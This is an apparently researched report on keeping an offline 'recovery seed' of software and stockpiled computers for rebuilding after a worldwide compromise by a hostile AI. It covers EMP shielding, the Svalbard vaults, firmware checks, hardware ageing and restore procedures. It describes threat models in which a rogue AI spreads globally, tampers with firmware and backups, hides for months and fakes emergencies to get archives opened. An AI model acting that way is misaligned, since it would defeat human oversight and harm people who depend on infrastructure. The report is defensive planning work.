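A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that can create damaging voltages in wires and circuits over a wide area. Arnesen (2025) writes in *Nukleær elektromagnetisk puls (NEMP) og moderne infrastruktur* that the war in Ukraine has put nuclear threats back on the agenda. But in a conflict with a hostile AI, people might set off the pulse themselves.

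In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers whether detonating nuclear warheads in space could let the United States stop an AI that had spread worldwide. The aim would be to destroy the electronics the AI runs on. Few other methods would let one country act so quickly and so widely.

Vermeer finds using nuclear electromagnetic pulses against a hostile AI highly unattractive except in the most extreme circumstances. Each explosion would produce a very strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Other nuclear powers might mistake them for a first strike. The pulses could also wreck the power grid while the AI survived in shielded machines or restored itself from backups. But people would open a recovery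 seed only in extreme circumstances, so its builders should assume that a government might use such pulses anyway.

The benchmark for the fast part of the pulse is a peak field of 50,000 volts per metre. In a wire 1 cm long, that creates about 500 volts, enough to destroy small components. Longer wires pick up more. Shielding of d decibels divides the field by 10^(d/20), so each 20 dB reduces it tenfold.

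| Shielding | Field inside | Voltage in a 1 cm wire |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 V/m | 500 V |
| 20 dB (metal-clad building without windows) | 5,000 V/m | 50 V |
| 40 dB | 500 V/m | 5 V |
| 60 dB | 50 V/m | 0.5 V |

Brick and concrete give less than 20 dB of shielding. For 40 dB or more, the archivist needs a well-made metal enclosure with tight seams. Any cable through its wall can carry the pulse inside, so spare drives and computers should be unplugged and their leads kept in the box. Vermeer stresses that nobody can predict the damage well, because it also depends on each device's design, which way it faces and whether it is switched on.

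The storage media themselves are mostly safe. Paper, film, glass and optical discs have no circuits. Tape stores data magnetically, but an electric field of 50,000 volts per metre comes with a magnetic field of only about 0.17 millitesla. That is roughly three times the Earth's magnetic field and less than a thousandth of the strength needed to erase a modern tape. Hard disks and flash drives contain circuits, so they belong in the metal box.

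Agerup and colleagues add that a pulse can switch off alarms and cameras and open electronic locks. The store should therefore have a mechanical lock, which a hostile AI also couldn't hack.

### The mine on Svalbard

The Arctic World Archive holds GitHub's reels and manuscripts, films and other records from more than 30 countries. BBC's *Visit the Arctic vault holding back-ups of great works* describes a walk along old rail tracks, 300 metres into the mountain, to a metal door. Behind the door is a shipping container full of film in silver packets, and GitHub's reels are in another large metal box at the back. All Things Nordic (2026) also mentions concrete barriers and steel gates. Staff bring new deposits three times a year.

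The mine is in permafrost, so it stays below freezing all year without power, which suits film. Its founder told the BBC that the vault would protect its contents even if the permafrost thawed. That may be right, but in 2016 meltwater ran into the entrance tunnel of the nearby Svalbard Global Seed Vault and froze before reaching the seeds.

Skogan and colleagues found normal radiation and few airborne microbes inside, but ammonia levels were 16 times higher than at an observatory elsewhere on Svalbard. They also found fungus growing on the container's plywood floor and suggested replacing the floor with steel. This is worth doing because fungi can break down gelatine.

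The archive also advertises Svalbard as demilitarised and politically stable, and its founder told the BBC it was far away from wars, but these claims became harder to believe in 2026. Political Wire's *Putin Is Testing NATO On Norway's Remote Arctic Islands* (2026) quotes a Politico report on growing fears that Russia could use the islands to test NATO militarily. Newsweek (2026) reports that President Putin has approved an Arctic strategy that includes long-term development of Russia's settlements there. Jonassen (2026), in *A New Svalbard*, links the planned renewal of critical infrastructure in Longyearbyen, the main town, to the greater focus on security in the region.

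The Svalbard Treaty of 1920 bars naval bases and fortifications but doesn't keep warships away. A Norwegian frigate patrolled the islands this autumn, as the navy does every year, to assert sovereignty (Edvardsen, 2026, *The Norwegian Frigate HNoMS Fridtjof Nansen on Svalbard Patrol*). In December, Norway's defence minister said that NATO had plans to defend Svalbard and that no current Russian activity threatened Norwegian sovereignty there (Teige, 2026, *Sandvik Says Norway Has Plans to Defend Svalbard*).

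In *Time to Strengthen the 1920 Svalbard Treaty*, Bouffard (2026) proposes that Norway register and inspect technical infrastructure on the islands. If that included data vaults, inspectors would also have access to them.

A war would probably not damage film stored deep in a mountain on Svalbard, but it could easily close the airport, and then nobody could fetch the reels for months. Svalbard is therefore a good place for a last-resort copy, as long as other copies are kept elsewhere.

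### When people needed the Seed Vault

The Seed Vault, a few hundred metres from the archive, is a reserve that people have had to use. It holds duplicates of seed collections from around the world, about 1.4 million samples by 2026, according to Masud (2026) in *Inside Svalbard*.

ICARDA, an agricultural research centre near Aleppo in Syria, was one of the first depositors in the Svalbard seed vault, in 2008. War broke out in 2011, and most of the centre's staff left the following year. Those who remained sent another 14,363 samples there between 2012 and 2014. By then the vault held duplicates of 83% of the collection (Crop Trust, *An International Rescue Mission from Syria to Svalbard*, 2020), and other seed banks held most of the rest.

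ICARDA couldn't return to Aleppo, so it rebuilt the collection in Lebanon and Morocco with seeds from Svalbard. It withdrew about 38,000 samples in 2015, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault returns seeds to Syrian Gene Bank* (2015). It withdrew more than 50,000 in 2017 and, by its own count, the last 24,049 in 2019. The seeds germinated well. The war destroyed only 1,657 of the 141,052 samples in the original collection. Crop Trust's *More than 50,000 seeds withdrawn from seed vault* reports that shipping to and from Svalbard had cost just over $75,000 by 2017.

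Growing the seeds took far more work than fetching them. ICARDA has regenerated more than 30,000 samples a year since 2016, yet Crop Trust expects the reconstruction to continue until at least 2030. ICARDA also restocked the vault as it went, returning 42,729 new samples by August 2019, according to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Withdrawal of ICARDA Aleppo seeds accomplished*. People who open a recovery seed should likewise make fresh sealed copies before they use up or damage the old ones.

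The seed bank had advantages that a software archive might lack. Nobody was trying to corrupt the reserve, and the last boxes could leave Longyearbyen on an ordinary airliner. Seeds shipped during the war were also as trustworthy as those shipped earlier, because the fighting near Aleppo didn't alter them. Software copied during an attack would be less trustworthy than earlier copies, because the attacker might have altered it.

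## Stockpiling computers and spare parts

Archived software needs a trustworthy computer to run on, whereas ICARDA could plant its seeds in ordinary fields. Erasing a computer's disk doesn't remove altered firmware, which can change even a perfect copy of Debian as it loads. Spies have used this technique since at least 2018.

Staff could rewrite a suspect PC's main firmware chip with an external programmer, but its disk, network card, keyboard and other parts also contain firmware. For many of these parts, nobody outside the manufacturer has a clean image or a practical way to install one, so staff may be unable to clean the machine completely.

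A sealed machine that has never been connected to a network needs little of this work. No remote attacker could have altered it since it left the factory, so the only suspects are the people who designed, built and delivered it. If it also left the factory before the cut-off date, the hostile AI should have had no part in making it. Companies have bought replacement hardware in bulk after ordinary attacks, but after a worldwide compromise the factories would be suspect too.

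### Which machines to choose

An archivist who sets the cut-off at the end of 2025 now has to buy old stock, and the supply is shrinking. Unopened stock is best. The label on the box often gives the date of manufacture, and many chips carry a code for the year and week they were made. A refurbished office PC from 2022 is cheaper and easier to find, but it has spent years online, and the refurbisher may have updated its firmware. It is still fine for practice and for some spare parts.

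Buying computers from several makers limits the damage from a flaw or backdoor in one design. Different brands can still share a flaw, because a few companies write the firmware for most PCs and one factory may build for several brands. Choosing different processor designs, such as Intel, AMD and ARM, and firmware from different suppliers works better than relying on brand names.

Repairs will have to use whatever is in the store. Desktop PCs with standard power supplies, plug-in memory and ordinary disks are easy to mend, and three broken ones may contain enough parts for two that work. Many laptops have soldered memory, but a few are worth keeping because each combines a screen, a keyboard and a battery. The archive should hold a printed service manual for every model. Some projects publish processor designs that owners can inspect, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About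 AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that these processors are far slower than the best AI hardware.

Before buying many computers of one model, the archivist should erase one, then install its operating system and start it with no network connection. Recent Macs fail this test because an erased Mac has to contact Apple's servers before anyone can use it. The Home edition of Windows 11 normally requires an internet connection during set-up, though the same PC may run Linux without one.

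### Equipment that depends on its maker's servers

Some equipment stops working when its maker withdraws an online service. *You Bought It, They Bricked It* (Humphries, 2026) gives several examples. Spotify discontinued its $90 Car Thing, a music player for cars, five months after launch, and later disabled every unit and told owners to recycle them. Nest bought the company behind Revolv, a $299 hub for controlling household devices, and shut down the service that the hubs needed. Belkin also shut down the service for its Wemo products, which lost app control and remote access.

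Few household gadgets belong in a recovery reserve, but some network equipment, cameras and printers share their dependence on the maker's online service. A worldwide compromise could cut off every maker's service on the same day. It would be worse if a server kept running under the attacker's control, because devices that trusted it would accept the attacker's commands.

Apple's discontinued AirPort routers are a milder case. They run without a server, but owners need Apple's AirPort Utility to configure them, and it may not work on the 2026 versions of Apple's operating systems. Humphries used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to work out how the utility communicates with the routers and to write a replacement, which worked on six models with four firmware versions. Humphries estimates that repeating the work would take four or five days of human effort instead of months.

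The project still needed about 870 rounds of testing and billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. At one stage the replacement sent the right settings in three messages instead of one, and the router rejected them. A version that worked on one router failed on an older router model. Humphries also had to reset routers by hand after experiments left them unusable.

An organisation could use this method now to free equipment it already owns, but it shouldn't count on having a powerful AI model during a recovery. The replacement program would also be AI-written code from 2026, which belongs only in a late layer. For an AirPort router, storing an old Mac with the original utility is simpler.

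The method replaces the program that manages a device and leaves the device's firmware unchanged. It doesn't help when the device still needs a secret key that only its maker holds, a remote check by the maker, or the maker's online service. Humphries argues that makers should hand over control of such devices when they end support, and should warn buyers before the sale if they won't. Until that happens, the archivist should ask for a written list of the functions that need a server, then check the list by using the device offline for at least a month.

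### The parts people forget

A store full of computers can still be useless for want of a cable.

| Item | What it is for | What to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Network switches and cables | Connecting the rebuilt machines | Simple switches with no settings page or online account |
| Tape and disc drives | Reading the archive | Two of each, with adapter cards and drivers |
| Firmware programmers | Reading and rewriting firmware chips | Clips for several chip shapes, and an adapter for low-voltage chips |
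| Displays | Seeing error messages before the network works | Models whose sockets match the computers, plus adapters |
| Keyboards and mice | Typing the first commands | Wired ones, since an attacker nearby may interfere with wireless ones |
| Power supplies | Replacing a part that often fails | Standard sizes from two makers, with fuses |
| Printers | Printing instructions, labels and digests | A laser printer with a USB cable and spare toner, because liquid ink dries out |
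| Blank discs and disks | Making copies for other sites | Several brands |
| Small parts and tools | Repairs | Coin cells, fans, screws, a multimeter and a soldering iron |
| Generator or solar panels | Working through a power cut | Models with simple controls and no app |

Keyboards, displays and printers also contain processors. A compromised keyboard could send commands that nobody typed, so these items need to be bought and stored as carefully as the computers.

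Staff can find out what is missing by carrying the boxes into an empty room and building a small working network using only what is in them. They will probably find that they need an adapter that was not packed.

### Buying and checking the machines

An attacker who knows which parcel is going to the archive can tamper with it on the way. The US National Security Agency has done this with network equipment, according to documents that Edward Snowden leaked. The safest approach is to visit ordinary shops in several towns, choose boxes by rolling dice, pay cash and carry them away. Buyers should keep the plan off networked computers, including the purchasing system and their calendars.

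A large organisation may not be allowed to buy this way. It could instead order several hundred PCs for normal office use and roll dice on delivery to choose the ones for the archive. To be sure of reaching the archive, an attacker would have to alter most of the order, which would make discovery more likely.

Staff should check each machine before sealing it.

1. With the machine unplugged, clip a programmer to the main firmware chip and copy the contents twice. If the copies differ, the clip probably has a poor connection.
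2. Record one digest for the program code and another for the whole chip. The chip also stores serial numbers and settings, so the second digest will differ between machines and may change after the first start.
3. Compare the code with that of other machines of the same model and firmware version, bought elsewhere.
4. Start the machine from a read-only disc with no network connection, and run hardware tests for a day.
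5. Copy the firmware again and investigate any change in the program code.
6. Put the machine in an antistatic bag that keeps out moisture, and close it with a tamper-evident seal. Glitter nail varnish over the seam works well because its pattern is hard to reproduce. Print photographs of the pattern and keep them at another site.

Many PCs have a security chip or built-in function that can measure the firmware and report a digest, but this is a poor substitute for the external programmer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes how a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's version in 2020, despite its high security certification. It also cites an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in Intel's and AMD's hardware security technologies in 2024.

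Staff should also take a few machines apart, because labels can be misleading. *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) describes memory cards sold as the same 2 GB Kingston product. Investigators dissolved the cases in acid and found very different components inside, and they suspected that some cards came from unauthorised production runs. The paper proposes photographing a chip's circuits with infrared light, which leaves the chip intact. This can reveal a swapped chip or a large addition, but not a change to a few transistors.

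Suppose an archivist buys 30 machines and takes apart three chosen at random. If an attacker has altered ten of the 30, there is a 72% chance that at least one of the three is altered. If the attacker has altered only one, the chance is 10%. To detect the attack, the archivist also has to recognise the alteration.

These checks can still miss some tampering and backdoors. The chip programmer reads only the main firmware chip, not the firmware inside the disk or the processor. A seal can reveal only tampering that happens after it is applied, and a skilled intruder can open and reclose many commercial seals. If every machine of a model left the factory with the same backdoor, comparing them would not reveal it. A chip that matches its design exactly can also be malicious, because the design itself may contain a backdoor.

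Scher and Thiergart consider how rival governments could come to trust the hardware in a shared data centre. They find it unclear what would convince both sides that nobody in the long supply chain had added a weakness, and think it might take years of joint work. An archivist with an ordinary budget can't check hardware any more thoroughly, so the manufacturing date is the strongest evidence that a hostile AI didn't alter the chips.

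### How stored electronics age

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes a series of standards for storing electronic parts longer than a year. IEC's *Electronic components* (2017) covers how parts deteriorate and mentions systems that people expect to repair for 40 years or more. IEC's *Electronic components* (2020), which covers capacitors, relays, quartz crystals and fuses, warns that following the standard does not guarantee that stored parts will work.

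Flash memory loses charge faster when it is warm and when its cells are worn. The figures for drives come from an industry standard that Cox (2011) reproduces, and those for firmware chips come from Micron's *NOR Flash Cycling Endurance and Data Retention* (2013), which covers the kind of flash that usually holds a PC's main firmware.

| Memory | Wear | How long it should keep data |
|---|---|---|
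| Consumer drive | All of its rated life | 1 year at 30 °C |
| Server drive | All of its rated life | 3 months at 40 °C |
| Firmware chip | 100,000 rewrites | 1 year at 55 °C |
| Firmware chip | Up to 10,000 rewrites | 10 years at 55 °C |
| Firmware chip | Fewer than five rewrites | 20 years at 70 °C |

The limits on storing solid-state drives without power apply only to worn-out drives, according to Dell's support note *PowerEdge*. But IBM's *Potential for SSD data loss after extended shutdown* warns that a drive may fail as well as lose data. The archivist should therefore store new drives, keep the software on optical discs or tape, and include some hard disks and a way to start each machine without any drive.

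The main firmware chip is probably one of the more durable parts, because most owners rewrite it only a few times. Microchip's *Data Retention* projects failures in far fewer than one in a million cases over 100 years at 25 °C. Such projections are based on much shorter tests. Micron heats chips to 125 °C for up to 1,000 hours and uses the Arrhenius law to estimate their life at lower temperatures, much as Microsoft's researchers did with glass.

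If a chip loses its contents, staff can restore them with a programmer and the archived image. IEC advises storing programmable parts blank, if their maker agrees, and keeping the programming equipment with them. That is good advice for spare firmware chips, but chips already in a computer have to keep their contents. Staff should check those contents against the recorded digests when they open the bag.

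Capacitors, which smooth the supply of electricity to the chips, are a bigger worry. A common type, the aluminium electrolytic capacitor, contains a liquid and metal foil coated with a thin insulating layer of oxide. Teverovsky (2023) explains that these capacitors leak more current after long storage, probably because the liquid dissolves or penetrates the oxide. Staff can rebuild the oxide layer by applying voltage through a resistor, a process called re-forming. If they apply full power too suddenly, hydrogen can build up and burst the capacitor, according to KEMET's *aluminum electrolytics and applied power*. The liquid also dries out over the years, and re-forming can't replace it.

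Advice on how long capacitors can be stored varies. KEMET's *rebuilding the dielectric* recommends re-forming them after more than 18 months in storage if the leakage has increased. According to an email from Eric Smith in Thelen (2006), *Tricks for Capacitors*, an American military handbook suggests inspecting capacitors every three to six years and discarding them after 12. A guide for power companies from the electricity research institute EPRI notes that little guidance exists.

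Experience with old machines is more encouraging. Thelen helped restore an IBM 1401, a computer from around 1960 that had been switched off for at least 20 years. The team tested more than 100 of its capacitors and none failed. They did damage one capacitor in a related machine when they forgot to re-form it. Smith, who worked on another museum computer, found that capacitors unpowered for 30 years or more almost always needed re-forming but then almost always met their original specifications.

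These were mostly large, high-quality capacitors, so the small ones in a cheap PC may not last as well. Thelen also recommends replacing old capacitors rated above about 400 volts, after an alarming test of an old amplifier. The main capacitor in a PC's power supply is often rated near that level, which is another reason to store spare power supplies.

Polymer capacitors, which use a solid conductor instead of a liquid, are now common on motherboards and should last longer. *Stress test of Al polymer capacitors* (2025) gives two rules for estimating how long capacitors last in use. The life of a liquid capacitor doubles for every 10 °C of cooling, while one maker says that a polymer capacitor lasts ten times as long for every 20 °C. By the polymer rule, 2,000 hours at 125 °C is equivalent to 228 years at 65 °C, compared with only about 15 years by the liquid rule.

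Batteries are the easiest problem to solve. The coin cell that runs a PC's clock lasts roughly ten years and may leak, so staff should store cells separately and replace them regularly. Coin cells contain no software, so people could safely use new ones from any shop during a recovery. A laptop battery, however, contains a small controller with firmware. It also loses charge, and may swell or stop recharging if nobody tops it up, so the archivist should choose laptops that run from the mains with the battery removed.

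Moisture causes corrosion, especially where dirt contains chlorine or fluorine. IEC's *Electronic components* (2018) covers moisture-barrier bags, drying agents, cards that change colour in damp air, and storage in dry nitrogen. For a few dozen computers, sealed moisture-barrier bags are enough if each contains a drying agent and one of these cards. If the store is cold, staff should let each bag warm up before opening it, or water will condense on the circuits.

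Tin plating can also grow fine metal hairs, called whiskers, which cause short circuits. One shut down a reactor at the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut in 2005. Adding lead to the tin mostly prevents whiskers, but European rules removed lead from most electronics in 2006, so newer machines are more vulnerable. IEC tells users to consider the risk but gives no growth rate.

Cold storage slows most kinds of ageing but may encourage whiskers to grow. A trade column in I-Connect007 suggests 12 °C as the best compromise, with humidity below 5%. IEC warns that very dry air can cause damaging static electricity. Keeping the air dry only inside antistatic bags protects parts from both moisture and static.

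Fans, rubber rollers and lubricants age as well. Printers and tape drives depend on all three, so they may fail before the computers do.

### Whether to switch the machines on

Running a machine now and then re-forms its capacitors and reveals faults while replacements are still on sale. It can also preserve data on a flash drive. Intel's *SSD Data retention* explains that if a drive can hold data for a year, rewriting the data once a year will preserve it indefinitely. Reading a few files may not be enough.

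But each session means breaking a seal and giving somebody access to the machine. That person might insert an infected disc, damage a socket or swap a part. There is no need to take this risk with every machine every year.

A reasonable compromise is to keep one machine of each model as a test unit and run it for one day a year. Staff would open, run and reseal the others in rotation, each once every three to five years. They should connect each machine only to power and to a screen and keyboard from the reserve, and start it from a read-only disc. If a test unit develops a fault that looks like ageing, they should check every machine of that model.

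The interval is longer than KEMET's 18 months but within the military handbook's range. If the annual tests show rising failures, staff can shorten the interval.

### How many machines to store

Suppose the recovery needs ten working computers after ten years, and each stored machine has an 80% chance of working. Thirteen is the smallest number of machines that would leave at least ten working on average (13 × 0.8 = 10.4), but the chance of having at least ten is only 75%.

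If each of n machines has a chance p of working and failures are independent, the chance that at least k machines work is the sum of C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for every i from k to n. C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i machines from n.

| Machines stored | Chance that at least ten work |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10.7% |
| 13 | 74.7% |
| 15 | 93.9% |
| 17 | 98.9% |
| 18 | 99.6% |

So the archivist needs 18 machines for a better than 99% chance of having enough that work. If each machine had a 90% chance of working, 14 would be enough. At 70% it would take 21, and at 50% it would take 33.

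The 80% is an assumption, since the storage standards give no such figure for whole computers. An archivist could get a rough estimate by buying 20 unopened PCs from 2016 and switching them on. If 16 worked, the best estimate would be 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%.

A shared defect would make the calculation useless. In the early 2000s, several Taiwanese companies sold capacitors containing a faulty liquid, and motherboards from many brands failed after a few years. The next table uses an invented 5% chance that any given model has a defect that disables every machine of that model.

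| Stock | Chance that at least ten work | Chance that shared defects disable everything |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of one model | 94.6% | 5% |
| 6 of each of three models | 92.9% | 0.01% |
| 27 of one model | 95.0% | 5% |
| 9 of each of three models | 99.2% | 0.01% |

Splitting the stock among three models makes a total loss very unlikely. With only 18 machines, though, it slightly lowers the chance of having ten that work, because losing one model leaves just 12. With nine of each model, losing one still leaves 18. The archivist who bought 30 machines and took three apart would have nine of each, provided that one of each model went to the inspectors.

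Storing nine machines of each model also provides enough broken ones to strip for parts. The three models should differ in their capacitors and power supplies as well as their brands, because a defective component shared by all three could disable every machine.

### Earlier reserves of electronics

Armed forces, railways and power companies often use equipment for decades after manufacturers have stopped making its chips. When a manufacturer announces that it will discontinue a chip, these customers may place one last order to cover all future repairs. IEC describes such "lifetime buys" as common. Armed forces seldom publish how many chips they hold, but Rochester Electronics, which specialises in discontinued chips, advertises a stock of more than 15 billion.

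Customers who run short of old parts have to search for leftover stock. In 2002 NASA was looking on eBay for Intel 8086 chips, a 1978 design, to maintain test equipment for the Space Shuttle's boosters. It also bought old medical equipment to strip for parts.

Leftover stock of old electronics is often fake. In 2012 a US Senate committee reported about 1,800 cases of suspected counterfeit electronics in the military supply chain over two years, involving more than a million parts. The same year, government investigators bought 16 military-grade parts from online sellers, and none was genuine. An archivist who waits a few years to buy today's computers will face the same market, so it is much safer to buy them while ordinary shops still have unopened stock.

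Another option is to keep repairing old machines. A messaging system for US nuclear forces ran on 1970s IBM computers and used 8-inch floppy disks until the Air Force replaced the disks in 2019. Technicians kept it running by repairing individual components on its circuit boards, sometimes under a microscope. This required rare skills as well as spare parts.

Electricity companies keep spare transformers because a large one can take more than a year to replace. Since 2006, dozens of American utilities have belonged to a sharing scheme. If terrorists destroy a member's substation and the president declares an emergency, the other members must sell it spares. However, many large transformers are built for a particular site and may not fit another. Engineers have tested transformers designed to be easy to move and to fit many substations. In a 2012 trial, they took three from St Louis to Houston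 and had them running within a week. Organisations that want to share a reserve of computers should agree on compatible models in advance.

Stockpiled equipment may not work when it's needed if maintenance stops. The US national stockpile of medical supplies held thousands of ventilators for a pandemic, but a maintenance contract lapsed in 2019, and more than 2,000 were unavailable when Covid-19 arrived. California received 170 that didn't work, and a fuel-cell company repaired them within days. A hospital waiting for a recovery seed may not have a company nearby that can make repairs, so the yearly test needs a named person responsible for it and a protected budget.

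## Restoring from the archive and rehearsing it

Even with sound discs and working computers, people restoring from the archive can make many mistakes. They will be tired, hurried and unable to look anything up, and a mistake on the first day could ruin a copy or let the attacker in. They need printed step-by-step instructions that someone has tested in advance.

### From the sealed copy to a small network

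This procedure assumes several sealed copies at different sites and at least two reserve machines of different makes.

1. Confirm the need. Two named people decide together, in person, using criteria they wrote down earlier. They should have at least two kinds of evidence from unconnected computers, such as altered firmware on one machine and a wrong digest on another. Stop if everything they know arrived by telephone, email or screen, because an attacker may be faking an emergency to get the archive opened.
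2. Take one copy. Compare its seal with the printed photographs, sign the paper log and leave the other copies sealed. If the seal is broken or a disc is missing, leave that copy alone and go to another site.
3. Open it in a clean room, an isolated place with trusted equipment. Phones, watches and anything else with a radio stay outside, and somebody at the door writes down every object that enters. If a reserve machine turns out to have a working wireless card, set that machine aside.
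4. Check the digests on two reserve machines. A drive that reads 18 MB a second needs about six hours for the 374 GB distribution. A few unreadable files probably mean decay, so carry on and replace them later. A file that reads perfectly but has the wrong digest is far more serious, because discs carry error-correcting data and seldom return wrong data unnoticed. If that happens, or the list's own digest is wrong, install nothing from this copy.
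5. Make working copies on new discs, check them on the second machine and put the original away. If two brands of blank disc both fail, stop using that drive. Don't open another sealed copy until somebody knows what went wrong, since the same drive could ruin both.
6. Install one machine from the oldest layer that supports it, after checking its firmware. The usual failure is dull, such as a missing driver or an installer that wants a network. Look for the missing piece in the other layers, and stop if the only idea left is to fetch it from outside.
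7. Test the machine. Compile the same program on two machines and compare the results, then make the new machine do its real job while another one records everything it sends over a cable. If it sends a message that nobody can explain, switch both off and don't erase them, because they are evidence.
8. Build a network of three or four tested machines, with a simple switch and new passwords. Add further machines one at a time and watch the traffic for a few hours after each. If something unexpected appears, unplug the switch and test each machine alone again.

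The decision in step 1 is likely to be the hardest, because early signs of an attack are often ambiguous. Two days before criminals encrypted the British Library's servers in October 2023, its monitoring system blocked suspicious activity. Staff scanned for vulnerabilities and studied the logs. They found nothing obviously malicious, reset a password and unblocked the account, according to the library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024).

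People may also disagree about who is attacking. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which players took the roles of senior US officials during a massive cyberattack. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. The archive's keepers can avoid most of that argument, because opening one copy makes sense whoever the attacker is. Opening it also does little harm while the others stay sealed, so the criteria for opening the first copy can be fairly loose and those for the second much stricter.

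### Running old software while the attacker is active

Frozen software has flaws that attackers know about, so its users have to stop attackers from reaching those flaws. The rebuilt network should have no outside connection, not even for setting the clocks. A firewall is a poor substitute because it is also a computer running old software.

Each machine should run as few services as possible. A service is a program that waits for messages from other machines, and anyone who can send it a message can try to exploit its flaws. A machine that only compiles programs needs no services, and a team with three or four computers can carry files between them on discs. Programmers can also recompile the kernel without drivers their machines don't use. This removes many flaws, since a lot of the recently fixed ones were in old or obscure drivers.

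An outgoing one-way link suits a rebuilt control room that has to publish readings, because nothing can come back along it. An incoming link is riskier, because it can carry hostile files. Installing one link in each direction would create a two-way connection and lose the protection of a one-way link.

The team will eventually need a service that has a known flaw, and will have to repair it inside the clean room. For example, in the Linux file-sharing flaw from 2003, a reply can be too long for its buffer. A kernel programmer can use that description to write a fix that checks the length first. A second programmer reads the change, both compile it on separate machines and compare digests, and somebody tests it with an oversized request. The team should treat any repair that arrives from outside, even on paper, as only a hint, because an attacker could circulate a "fix" that adds a new weakness.

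If two people can finish five repairs a day (an invented figure), a thousand repairs would take them 200 working days. Switching off a flawed service takes a minute, so that should be the first choice.

Rebuilt sites will eventually have to exchange data. Couriers can carry write-once discs at first. Later, two sites can share a private cable with reserve equipment at both ends, which keeps them off the public internet. Power, water and medical services would normally get the first such links. Each link lets an infected site infect the other, so staff should be able to unplug it without asking anyone.

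### Bringing in data from the compromised world

A hospital rebuilding its computers needs the patient records stored on its old, untrusted machines. Opening a document can compromise a computer, just as running a program can, though people tend to worry less about documents. The software that opens a document has to interpret a complicated format, and a flaw in that software may let a specially made file run its own instructions. Office files can also contain macros, which are small programs inside the document, and PDF files can contain scripts.

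Paper is the safest way to bring in documents from outside. Somebody prints the document outside, and the team types it in or scans it with a scanner from the reserve. The scanner makes a new file, so nothing hidden in the old one survives. Scanning a QR code from outside is unsafe because it copies data chosen by a stranger straight into a program. Paper works for a drug list or a wiring diagram but is impractical for a million records.

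Operators can import large tables as plain text on write-once discs. Before any other program opens the file, a short program checks that each line has the right number of fields, each field has an allowed length, and only expected characters appear. A programmer can write this checker in about a hundred lines and have a colleague read them all.

The team opens documents with pictures and layout on a sacrificial computer, one it is willing to lose. That computer converts each page to a grid of coloured dots, and the team passes on only the grid. Some security-minded journalists already treat suspicious PDFs this way. The program that displays the grid can be tiny, since almost any sequence of dots is a valid picture. An A4 page at 150 dots per inch has about 2.2 million dots and takes up 6.5 MB at three bytes per dot, so a 100 GB disc holds around 15,000 pages. The sacrificial computer never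 joins the rebuilt network, and the team doesn't take discs back out of it for reuse.

Programs should stay outside unless their digests match ones in the archive's printed list, in which case the archive probably has them already.

These methods protect the computers but can't show whether the data are true. Hospital staff could compare 300 randomly chosen records with paper files or with the patients themselves. If 1% of the records were false, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A clean sample is good evidence against widespread tampering, but this check would almost certainly miss changes to the allergy records of ten particular people.

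A document can also do harm just by persuading someone. A forged ministry memo might tell the team to connect to a "verified" update server. If an instruction would change the procedure, the team should confirm it in person with someone they know.

### Maersk's surviving disk

In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program aimed at Ukraine, through an update to Ukrainian tax software. It spread to the shipping company Maersk, which had installed the tax software on one computer. The fullest account of what followed is WIRED's *The Untold Story Of NotPetya, The Most Devastating Cyberattack In History* (2018), which relies largely on anonymous Maersk staff.

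Maersk found backups of almost all its servers, made three to seven days before the NotPetya attack. It found no backups of its domain controllers, the servers that record which users may access which systems. The company had about 150 of these and treated them as one another's backups because each copied its data to the others, but NotPetya wiped every one that was connected.

One in Ghana survived because a power cut had taken it off the network. Sending the several hundred gigabytes to England over the office's internet line would have taken days, and nobody in the office had a British visa. So an employee flew to Nigeria with the disk and handed it over at the airport to a colleague, who took it to London.

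Adam Banks, who ran Maersk's technology, remembers it differently. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*, he said the server was in Lagos and the company jet collected the disk. He thought the disk had saved as much as four weeks. In both accounts, Maersk recovered quickly because of an offline copy that nobody had planned. The index of Maersk's backups was also on an infected server, which is a good reason to print an archive's index.

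Maersk also set up something close to a clean room. It confiscated the old computer equipment at its recovery centre in Maidenhead, west of London, threatened to discipline anyone who used it, and bought new laptops from every electronics shop in town.

The disk from Africa would have been much harder to trust after an attack by a hostile AI. NotPetya's damage was obvious within minutes, so a machine that was offline during those minutes was safe from it. Banks says the power cut lasted 48 hours, but an attacker who had been hiding for 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage, would have had plenty of time to alter the disk before then. ISSP, a Ukrainian security firm, told WIRED that the hackers behind NotPetya had access to victims' networks for months before they released it. Even Maersk's few-day-old backups might therefore have contained something malicious, though there is no sign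 that they did.

### How many machines a day

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, said the company installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications in ten days, as quoted in ITPro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*. At headquarters in Copenhagen, help-desk staff lined up PCs 20 at a time on the cafeteria tables and went down the rows with USB sticks. No published account gives the time per batch, so we assume each took an hour and the work never stopped.

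One line then finishes 20 × 24 = 480 PCs a day, so 45,000 PCs take about 94 days. To finish in ten days, Maersk would have needed to complete 4,500 PCs a day, which requires ten lines running day and night. Deloitte, the consultancy that helped with the recovery, reports a slower pace of more than 60,000 laptop builds in five weeks.

| Reported pace | PCs a day | Lines working 24 hours a day | Lines working 8 hours a day |
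|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 in ten days (Snabe) | 4,500 | 10 | 29 |
| 60,000 in five weeks (Deloitte) | about 1,700 | 4 | 11 |

Deloitte's pace is easier to believe. According to WIRED, Maersk could not begin returning PCs to most of its staff until about two weeks after the attack, which is hard to reconcile with 45,000 finished machines on day ten. Some staff worked on the rebuild day and night for nearly two months, and Banks said that full recovery took three months.

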